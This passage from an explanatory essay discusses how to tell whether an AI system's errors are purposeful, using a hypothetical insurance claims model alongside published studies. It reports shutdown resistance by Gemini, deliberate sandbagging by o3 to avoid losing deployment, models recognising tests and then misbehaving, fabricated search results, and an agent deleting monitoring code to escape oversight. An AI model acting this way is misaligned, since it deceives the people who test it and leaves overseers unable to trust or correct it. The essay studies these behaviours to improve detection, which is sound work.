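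A different DeepMind experiment is more useful for identifying the purpose. The researchers restored the original instructions but sent the shutdown request only after Gemini had submitted its answers. Gemini complied in all 1,000 runs. Shutdown could no longer stop it from finishing the task, so this is the result we would expect if it had earlier resisted in order to finish. In that case, the resistance did have a purpose, which was to complete the task the user had set.

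The dispute over o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, is closer to the insurer's problem because it concerns wrong answers on a test, in this case multiple-choice arithmetic questions. According to the test's documentation, developers will not deploy a model that scores above 50% and will remove its knowledge of arithmetic. o3 sometimes deliberately underperforms on this test, a behaviour researchers call sandbagging. The earlier paper *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* concluded that o3 underperformed at least partly to avoid those consequences.

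Singh and Kroiz tried to remove any confusion about what the user wanted without telling the model to do its best. In one version, they added a changelog entry recording that the developers had removed the warning from the documentation that models see. In another, they deleted an opening line about testing whether the model could be deployed, lengthened the documentation and marked the warning as intended for developers. They designed both versions for DeepSeek R1, and both eliminated sandbagging in R1 and then in o3. At first they wrote that ambiguous instructions fully explained the behaviour of both models.

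A researcher on the earlier study objected that confusion couldn't explain why o3 underperformed when a high score threatened its deployment or knowledge, but not when a high score had unrelated effects. A researcher on the newer study replied that the prompt's opening line had mentioned deployment, so only a threat to deployment would conflict with it and cause confusion. The first researcher then reported results from prompts without that line, with 200 runs per condition. Many of these prompts still produced statistically significant sandbagging when a high score threatened deployment or knowledge, but none did when it had unrelated effects.

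The other side accepted that these results answered its objection, and had already withdrawn the claim that confusion fully explained o3's behaviour. The remaining disagreement is mostly about degree. The earlier study claims only that some of the sandbagging comes from avoiding the consequences, which the newer investigation's author considers plausible. Confusion remains a good explanation for R1's behaviour. The researchers could read R1's reasoning in full, but not o3's.

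The critic also argued that some combination of edits will make almost any misbehaviour disappear, so its disappearance is weak evidence of confusion. The reply was that these edits targeted a specific misunderstanding and that nobody had searched through dozens of alternatives. Both points are reasonable, but the consequence tests gave better evidence. Clearer instructions can suppress purposeful behaviour as well as confused behaviour. Confusion about instructions, however, shouldn't vary with consequences unless those consequences also change what the instructions seem to mean.

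The o3 experiments are the most relevant precedent for the claims model because they measured the accuracy of answers rather than a series of actions. They show that a consequence test can detect underperformance in a language model, but they give no reason to expect such underperformance in an image classifier, which can't read the documentation.

### How the tests can mislead

An edit may change more than the investigator intended. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* includes a case in which Kimi K2 Thinking had to write a prompt that would help an older model solve mathematics problems in general. Kimi often copied the answers to the practice problems into the prompt. It stopped when the researchers required it to write down after every turn whether it was at risk of doing this, and they attributed the original behaviour to poor judgement. But the requirement could also have suggested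 to Kimi that somebody was watching for copied answers, in which case the edit would have changed both its attention to the copying and its apparent chance of being caught.

One cause can also hide the effect of another. In the study of the investment email, moving the surveillance client from Myanmar to Sweden had no effect by itself, but noticeably reduced disclosure once the researchers removed several other reasons to disclose. On the insurer's new form, "policy verified" may already cause the model to pass most of the frauds that it would otherwise pass to avoid a review. Abolishing the review would then make little difference until the phrase was deleted too.

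Models may also notice that they are being tested. Singh and Kroiz distinguish a model that finds a situation artificial from one that infers what the test is for and adjusts its behaviour. In their email experiments, Kimi K2.5 mentioned a possible test in fewer than 10% of runs, and it behaved almost the same in those runs as in the others. This is some evidence that test awareness didn't affect its behaviour, but the model might have recognised the test in every run and mentioned it only occasionally. Models that recognise a test don't always behave better. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* cites work by Lindner and colleagues in which Gemini models recognised a test for a particular kind of misbehaviour and then deliberately misbehaved.

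A note on an insurance claim saying that nobody will review the label is unusual, so the model might treat it as a test or as false. The insurer could reduce this problem by putting the information where the prompt normally describes the review process. It could also make the notes true by suspending review for a random half of the claims.

Written reasoning may not reveal the cause of an answer. In the email experiments, Kimi endorsed many motives at once, and the motive it cited most often was not the one whose removal had the largest effect. To test the reasoning, investigators can replace it and see whether the answer changes. When *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* did this to models that were sandbagging, the right answer returned in some settings, including arithmetic, but not in a programming task, where the model's code didn't depend on the reasoning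 it had written beforehand.

The insurer can do the same when the model's reasoning mentions the review. It can replace that passage with an assessment of the claim that doesn't mention the review, then let the model finish. If the label changes, the passage probably mattered, although the new assessment may have supplied an argument for the new label. If the label stays the same, the review may still have influenced the model in a way the passage didn't express.

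### Reading the cause from activations

If a model's written reasoning is unreliable, a tool that reads its activations might be a better guide to purpose. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) reports a large test of this idea. Its system, CHIVE, searches a model's responses for unexpected behaviour. Another language model then investigates by editing the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measuring how often the behaviour still occurs.

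In one case, the language model Gemma-3-27B gave the output range of the function call randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when the correct range was 2 to 11. The function's inputs were named "max" and "min". Gemma made the error in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b". The original names apparently led Gemma to a range that the arithmetic didn't produce.

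Karvonen and colleagues then gave a predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, the original exchange and a proposed edit, and asked it to estimate the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. An edit counted as having an effect if it changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as having none if it changed it by 15 or less. Some predictors could also query one of three tools that translate a model's activations into words or labelled features. None of the tools improved on predictions made from reading the exchange alone. This result held for two target models and for predictors from three developers.

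The tools' descriptions usually included both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but rarely an explicit statement that one caused the other. For one tool, such a statement appeared for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect. The predictors therefore had to guess causes from concepts that merely appeared together.

Such tools looked more useful in earlier tests, but those tests mostly relied on models that researchers had fine-tuned to have a secret or an odd habit. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that this kind of narrow training leaves traces in a model's activations that simple tools can read, even on unrelated text. An investigator can then look for a concept that is unrelated to the text. Something in the prompt usually causes ordinary errors, so an investigator may find no such out-of-place concept.

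Karvonen and colleagues caution against overinterpreting the result. Most of the behaviours they studied were simple, and a complicated strategy might have a clearer internal representation. The tools may also help to detect what a model represents, such as the belief that it is taking a test, even if they don't show what that belief causes. The study excluded tools that alter activations, because using them would come close to running the experiment whose outcome the predictor had to guess. Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating causal claims based on activation readings as only suggestive until an experiment confirms them.

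Probes can still show whether the claims model had the right answer, because that question is only about what information is present. But this limits what the insurer can conclude if a tool detects the concept of an audit while the model processes a claim. The prompt mentions reviews, so the concept would probably appear whether or not it affected the label.

Asking the model to explain itself has a similar weakness. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict whether edits would change their own behaviour, and the models improved considerably, even on kinds of prompt they hadn't been trained on. But when two small models each learned from experiments on the other, each predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other did. The training had taught them how a model tends to behave, and there was no sign that either had special access to its own reasons. Even if the claims model's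 explanation is that the review didn't influence its verdict, the insurer still has to run the claim with both notes to check.

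## Weighing the results, and where no test can decide

To combine the results of its many tests, the insurer needs to know what each explanation predicts for each test. Here, goal misgeneralisation means labelling claims by whether a reviewer would find them suspicious, and a purposeful error means missing a fraud to avoid a graded review.

| Test | Broken skills | Shortcut | Goal misgeneralisation | Purposeful error |
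|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence on wrong answers | Often drifts towards the label frequencies in training | High when the cue is present | High when the substitute task has a clear answer | Unknown |
| Repeated runs | Errors may recur or scatter | Errors recur | Errors recur | Errors mostly recur |
| Removing the suspected cue or restoring the old form | Errors disappear if the input becomes readable | Errors disappear | Errors disappear only if the edit changes the answer to the substitute task | Errors remain, unless the edit changes the expected consequences |
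| Another developer's model | Same errors if it can't read the input either | Same errors if the cue misleads it too | Same errors if its training taught the same substitute | Same errors if it has the same aim |
| Clearer questions, brief tuning or a probe | Right answer stays out of reach | Right answer often available | Right answer available | Right answer usually available |
| Changing what the label brings about | No change | No change | No change | Errors change |

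A test helps choose between two explanations only if they predict different results. Reruns and confidence scores therefore do little to separate shortcuts from purposeful errors. Changing the consequences is the only test in the table that distinguishes purposeful errors from all three alternatives. The columns for shortcuts and goal misgeneralisation are similar because the two explanations overlap. The insurer seldom needs to choose between them, since the usual repair is the same.

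Suppose the insurer has now done the three remaining checks: deleting the words "policy verified" from the new form, comparing the model with the version saved before its training on grades, and changing the consequences on the retyped claims.

| Test | Result | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Ten runs on each claim | 180 errors recur every time | Chance explains few of the errors |
| Training on 50 checked claims | Error rate on the rest falls from 20% to 6% | The model's skills are mostly intact |
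| Deleting "policy verified" | 200 errors fall to 60 | The words cause about 140 errors |
| Retyping on the old form | 200 errors fall to 40 | Something else about the new form causes about 20 more |
| Another developer's model | Makes 130 of the same errors | A goal peculiar to the claims model is not the main cause |
| Version before training on grades, retyped claims | Makes 35 of the same 40 errors | That training explains about five errors |
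| No review, new form | 200 errors fall to 190 | The review explains at most about 21 errors |
| No review, retyped claims | 40 errors fall to 37 | The review explains at most about 11 errors |

The last figure comes from comparing the retyped claims one by one. Nine errors occurred only when the note announced a review, and six only when the note ruled one out. The difference is 3, with a 95% interval from about −5 to 11. The 40 remaining errors include 26 missed frauds and 14 false alarms, a much less one-sided split than in the original 200.

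A shortcut, trusting the printed words, caused about 140 of the 200 errors. The scanned text probably caused another 20 or so. These figures assume that the effects of the two causes add up, but a model that can't read part of a claim may also rely more on the words it can read. The remaining 40 errors have no established cause. Difficult claims or a second shortcut could explain them, and the tests can't rule out that a goal caused up to about 11 of them.

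### From a result to a probability

To work out from a test result the probability that a system is purposeful, an analyst needs three numbers: the probability before the test (the prior), how often the test is positive for purposeful systems, and how often it is positive for all others. As an invented example, suppose the prior is 1% and the test is positive for 80% of purposeful systems and 4% of others.

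Out of 10,000 systems, 100 make purposeful errors, and 80 of those test positive. Of the other 9,900, 396 test positive. So only 80 of the 476 positive results, or 17%, come from purposeful systems.

Using odds makes it easier to add further tests. The prior odds are 1 to 99. A positive result is 20 times as likely from a purposeful system as from any other, so it multiplies the odds by 20. A negative result multiplies them by 0.20/0.96, or about 0.21.

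| Evidence | Odds of a purpose | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| One positive result | 20 to 99 | 17% |
| Two positive results, second test independent | 400 to 99 | 80% |
| Two positive results, second test only repeats the first | 20 to 99 | 17% |
| One negative result | 0.21 to 99 | 0.2% |
| One negative result, if purposeful systems pass as often as others | 1 to 99 | 1% |

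A second positive result can raise the probability to 80% or leave it at 17%, depending on whether both tests can go wrong for the same reason. Suppose the word "review" changes the output of some models that have no goal. Two differently worded notes that both contain the word would then produce false positives on the same models. An insurer that asked two language models to look for signs of a goal in the claims model's reasoning would have a similar problem, because language models make many of the same errors.

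Most pairs of tests fall between the two extremes. Suppose that, among systems that tested positive the first time, 90% of the purposeful ones and 50% of the others also test positive on the second test. A second positive result then multiplies the odds that a system is purposeful by 1.8, which raises the probability from 17% to 27%.

The number of tests matters too. If an investigator runs 25 independent tests on a system with no purpose, and each has a 4% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is 64%. An investigator who reports only the positive result and leaves the negative ones out of the calculation will greatly overstate the evidence.

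The answer is also sensitive to the false-positive rate. If 1% of ordinary systems tested positive instead of 4%, one positive result would give a probability of 45%. If 20% did, the probability would be only 4%.

For the claims model, the consequence test on the retyped claims was negative. If the test has an 80% chance of detecting a purpose behind most of the 40 errors, this result lowers the probability of such a purpose from 1% to 0.2%. If a purpose were behind only five errors, the test would usually miss it, so the probability of that kind of purpose hardly changes.

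### Why the rates are unknown

To measure how often a test detects purposeful errors, researchers would need a set of systems known to make them, but few cases are confirmed. One of the closest to a confirmed case is o3's underperformance on arithmetic, but it occurred in a test that researchers had written, and they disagree about how much of it the consequences caused.

The wider evidence has similar limits. Uuk and colleagues rated strategic deception only "weakly plausible", although it had the broadest evidence base in their review, with seven assessments. They rated none of their 19 studies highly on whether its results would carry over to real use, and they think responsible research may never reach that standard for the most dangerous properties. Their preference for influential studies also probably favours striking positive results.

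Researchers can train models to misbehave and measure how often an investigator identifies the misbehaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues did this with a language-model agent as the investigator. The agent questioned each model, then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and succeeded if any guess was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of investigations with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with its best tool, a second model that wrote many openings for the model under investigation to continue.

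The results behind those averages vary widely. The best tool found the behaviour in 83% to 87% of investigations of models that had learned it from fictional documents describing it. Other models had learned the behaviour from example conversations. The tool's advantage on these was modest, and it largely disappeared when they had also received the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing. Detection rates therefore depend heavily on how a model acquired the behaviour. A purpose that arose naturally would have been acquired differently again, so these rates may not apply to it.

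The benchmark also provides no false-positive rate, because every target model has a hidden behaviour. An agent that always makes ten guesses would wrongly attribute hidden behaviours to a model that had none.

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* suggests a way to estimate both rates. Researchers would build two models that take the same bad action, one on purpose and the other by mistake, and see whether an investigation incriminates only the first. In an early attempt, the action was a payment to an address one letter away from a friend's. One model had instructions to pay the wrong address. The other paid the friend, and the researchers then edited its record to show the wrong address throughout. The design is promising, but a model following instructions is an artificial case of purpose.

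No test based on a system's outputs can reveal a goal if the system can imitate ordinary errors, because it can respond to each test as a system without that goal would.

### Goals and defects of reasoning

Even complete knowledge of a system's behaviour may leave its goal undetermined. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, reached this conclusion while studying how a machine could infer people's preferences from their behaviour. This is difficult because people reason badly in systematic ways. In one experiment the paper cites, the last digits of participants' social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. An observer would normally call this a defect of reasoning, but the same behaviour fits someone who reasons perfectly and wants to pay amounts close to a number they have just seen.

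Armstrong and Mindermann divide an agent into two parts. A reward function R scores each action in each situation, and so represents what the agent wants. A planner p turns a reward function into a policy π, a complete rule for acting, and so represents how the agent reasons, including its biases. The observer knows π and looks for a pair that produces it:

p(R) = π

For any policy π, a planner could return π whatever reward function it receives. Every reward function is therefore consistent with π under some planner, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any goal.

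Preferring the simplest pair may not rule out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces it, and they construct three absurd pairs that are almost as simple as any pair can be.

| Reward function | Planner | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Zero for everything | Returns π whatever the reward | The agent wants nothing and follows a fixed rule |
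| 1 for the action π takes, 0 for any other | Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | The agent wants to do exactly what it does |
| −1 for the action π takes, 0 for any other | Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | The agent wants to avoid everything it does, and always fails |

The second pair is the trivial utility function again. In any pair that fits the behaviour, applying the planner to the reward function gives the policy π, and a few more lines of code turn π into any of the three absurd pairs. So none of the three can be much longer than the simplest pair that fits.

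The goal can also be reversed. Let −p be the planner that treats every reward function as its opposite, so that −p(R) = p(−R). If (p, R) fits the behaviour, then (−p, −R) fits it too, because the two minus signs cancel. For example, the claims model could be aiming at correct labels, with a flaw that makes it trust printed words. Measured against that goal, it succeeds on 800 claims and fails on 200. The reversed pair aims at wrong labels but plans as if it were aiming at correct ones, with the same flaw, so it achieves its goal on only 200 claims. Both pairs produce the same labels, and their descriptions are about equally long.

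Changing the consequences doesn't avoid the problem, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy. If the situations include claims with different notes about reviews, the policy π already includes the model's responses to them. If removing the review had eliminated 150 missed frauds, the model might have been avoiding reviews, or it might have been aiming at correct labels but had a defect that made it underrate evidence of fraud whenever its own label would lead to a review. The experiment would show that the errors depend on the described consequence, but not whether the model's goal or its reasoning caused them.

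The argument is incomplete because the constructions show that the absurd pairs are nearly as simple as the simplest pair, but not that the sensible pair is more complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is, and their supporting arguments are mostly qualitative. A sensible pair must specify the size of every bias. Judgements of what is rational vary between cultures, and even with the order in which questions are asked, so choosing one version adds information that the behaviour doesn't contain. Nobody has found a simple procedure for separating people's wants from their mistakes.

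These arguments are suggestive at best. Human behaviour is complicated too, so a complicated pair might still be the shortest way to generate it. Small differences in length can also matter a lot. If each extra bit halves a description's weight, a pair that is ten bits shorter starts out about 1,000 times as probable. But the choice of programming language can change the lengths by more than ten bits, and Armstrong and Mindermann note that researchers have not settled what makes a language reasonable.

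The argument may also prove too much, because a similar one could be made about physics. A physicist explains events by combining laws with starting conditions, and could always replace them with an empty starting state and one "law" that lists everything that happens. Yet physicists seem to use simplicity successfully. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up post to the paper, answers that physical theories with identical predictions are interchangeable for making predictions, and contrasts this with preferences. An assistant serving a person's supposed wants would do opposite things under R and −R, even though both pairs predict the person equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the assistant does, its shortfall is at least half the largest possible under some reward function compatible with the person's behaviour.

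For a classifier, the most useful reply is that analysts have evidence beyond its behaviour, including how it was trained. If developers rewarded correct labels, training is unlikely to have produced a model that aims for wrong labels but chooses outputs that defeat that aim. This reasoning relies on assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and argue that people must share some of them because they often agree about each other's motives.

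The assumptions are less secure for a language model. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* warns that expectations about human motives may not transfer. One part of a network might drive an action while another part represents a negative judgement of it. It would then be hard to decide whether the system "knew" the action was wrong.

### Whether there is a goal to measure

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) go further and argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a measurement shows only how well a formal model fits the system it describes.

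Rajcic and Søgaard argue, in part, that goals have no natural level of detail. A tennis player might want to win a match, or to win it by a certain margin. Suppose the notes had shown that the claims model avoids reviews. Its goal could be to avoid reviews, to avoid low grades, or to avoid low grades only on large claims. A further experiment can distinguish any two of these, but there is always a more detailed goal that fits all the results so far. Rajcic and Søgaard think that definitions precise enough to prevent this would be impractical outside toy examples.

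They also object that existing measures treat the system as a single agent in an environment that doesn't respond to it. In their example, two mice look for the same cheese, and each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do. The calculation quickly becomes too large to do. An insurer has a similar problem if fraudsters learn which claims its model passes and adapt their claims to match.

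Looking inside the system is also difficult, because different internal mechanisms can produce the same goal-directed behaviour. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two artificial classification tasks, then trained probes to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The probes did no better than chance, and Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks don't encode goals directly. The experiment is weak support for such a broad claim, since the probes may just have been unsuitable. Testing a network on examples of both tasks would presumably have shown which one it had learned, so there was a real difference that the probes didn't detect in the weights.

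A description can still be useful without being uniquely correct. "This model avoids reviews" predicts that the labels will change with the insurer's review policy, and "this model trusts the printed words" predicts that they won't. Staff can check which prediction holds, and the insurer needs to know before it changes the policy. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* similarly treats motivations as simple factors that help explain behaviour across many contexts.

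Rajcic and Søgaard largely accept this reply. They want researchers to state the assumptions behind the measures and use them only in suitable settings, but they don't consider the measures fundamentally misguided. They would prefer to observe systems in realistic simulations, though they concede that the ways people use AI may change so that the simulations no longer represent them. For the insurer, "avoids reviews" should therefore mean a pattern of behaviour tested under stated conditions, because the tests don't justify a claim to have found the model's one true goal.

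### Seeing too much purpose, or too little

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on scheming AI with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Several of the ape researchers recorded their animals' most impressive signs without asking how often such signs would occur by chance. Herb Terrace, a psychologist who had hoped to converse with a chimpanzee called Nim, later documented every exchange between Nim and his trainers and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs.

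Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in studies of AI. Many studies lack control conditions, or treat any departure from perfect behaviour as a sign of bad intent, although random variation would produce some departures. In one study of language models playing chess, the definition of cheating included unexpected moves, on the grounds that the model might be trying to confuse its opponent. Summerfield and colleagues point out that the model might simply have made a bad move. Treating a missed fraud as an attempt to avoid review, without further evidence, would be the same mistake.

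They compare the problem to a tennis player who wrongly calls an opponent's serve out. An observer can't tell from one call whether the player is cheating or mistaken, and needs to know whether the pattern repeats. Even repetition doesn't settle the question, because a player with a poor view of one line would also make repeated errors in the same direction, just as the claims model missed 190 frauds largely because of two printed words.

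Summerfield and colleagues argue that the importance of an outcome shouldn't change how anyone assesses the evidence for it. Some researchers might object that scheming could do so much harm that any sign of it should count, but Summerfield and colleagues reply that this approach encourages groupthink and confirmation bias, and that weak claims damage the whole field's credibility. They say they want better methods because the risk deserves to be taken seriously.

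Their reply still allows for caution, because the stakes can affect the decision without changing the probability. Suppose a purposeful model would cost the insurer £2 million in undetected fraud, and a £10,000 precaution would prevent most of that loss. If the probability that the model is purposeful is 1%, the expected loss is £20,000, so the precaution is probably worth buying even though a purpose is unlikely.

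The opposite mistake is to explain away a real case. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* collects ten alarming incidents that seem to have benign explanations. In one, Claude Opus 4.5 fabricated search results after testers planted defamatory content about Anthropic, its developer. Anthropic's investigation found that the model had treated the content as an attack, which its training had taught it to ignore. The cases were chosen to show that bad actions often have innocent causes, so they can't be used to estimate how often this is true.

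Another concern in the post is what happens when the cause is not innocent. Observers have good reason to be sceptical, and exaggerated reports of AI misbehaviour make them more so. A capable misaligned model would probably act where it had plausible deniability, and a new claim form with known faults would provide it.

An investigator who judges each test result separately could miss a real goal. If the prior probability of a goal is 1%, reaching even odds takes a result that is 99 times as likely with a goal as without one. A result that is 20 times as likely raises the probability only to 17%, so the investigator might dismiss it. But three such results from independent tests together give odds of 8,000 to 99, or a probability of about 99%.

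Benign explanations therefore need the same tests as sinister ones. "The model was confused" is informative if it predicts which clarification will remove the errors. No result can support it if it would fit any result. Uuk and colleagues take a similar view of loss of control in general, arguing that weak evidence about a potentially catastrophic risk is a reason to gather better evidence in a structured way, rather than to dismiss the risk or raise an alarm.

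### Acting on an unresolved verdict

The insurer has to decide whether to keep using its model without knowing what caused the last 40 errors. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* explains why some remedies depend on the cause. If an AI agent deletes monitoring code because it is confused, a simple filter that blocks destructive commands until a user approves them may be enough. If the agent is deliberately escaping oversight, it will find a way around the filter. Retraining the claims model is similarly suitable if the model has learned a shortcut, but if it has a goal, retraining may leave that goal intact.

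Other measures are useful whichever cause is right. The most valuable is probably to check a random sample of the claims that the model labels genuine, drawn only after the model has given its labels. If the cause is a shortcut, the check provides correct labels for the claims that nobody would otherwise examine. If the cause is avoidance of review, a "genuine" label no longer guarantees that a claim will go unreviewed.

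The monthly sample needs to be large enough to show a change in the fraud rate. The model passes roughly 610 claims, of which 26, or about 4%, are fraudulent. A sample of 300 would contain about 13 frauds at this rate, and about 25 if the rate doubled. A sample of 30 would usually contain one or two at the current rate and two or three at double the rate, which is too small a difference to notice.

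The insurer should also stop printing "policy verified" on every form and fix the scanned text, since both have caused errors whichever explanation is correct. It can remove the description of grading from the model's prompt, which has almost no downside and withholds information that a model pursuing a goal would need. It should choose between versions of the model by comparing their errors on random samples of all claims. Choosing by the share of flagged claims that reviewers uphold would again favour a version that flags only the obvious frauds. It can also send the largest claims to a human whatever label the model gives.

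These measures fall between doing nothing and withdrawing the model. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes similar options for AI companies, which could accept a less useful but more closely monitored model, or give their safety teams more staff and computing power. Withdrawing the model would make sense for the insurer if missed frauds were very costly and the insurer couldn't afford enough checking.

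An unresolved case is worth keeping open only if someone can test it again. For AI agents, the post recommends saving at least the full message history and a snapshot of the files. Even these may not be enough if the agent used outside services that have since changed.

A classifier is easier to preserve. For each disputed claim, the insurer should keep the scanned image, the text the model actually received, the complete prompt, any written reasoning, and the probabilities of both labels. The insurer also needs the exact version of the model, the version from before the training on grades, and the sampling settings. If a supplier runs the model, the contract should require it to keep both versions, because without them nobody can repeat the consequence test.

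The insurer should also record who assigned each reference label, whether that person had seen the model's verdict, and how the claim eventually turned out. It should record every test it ran, including those that found nothing, and the prior and error rates it assumed. Summerfield and colleagues suggest registering plans in advance, which the insurer can do by writing down each explanation's predictions before the next test.

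It should also decide now which findings would reopen the case. One is a clear rise in missed frauds among the sampled claims. Another is a lower error rate on claims whose inputs indicated that staff would check them than on similar claims drawn at random.
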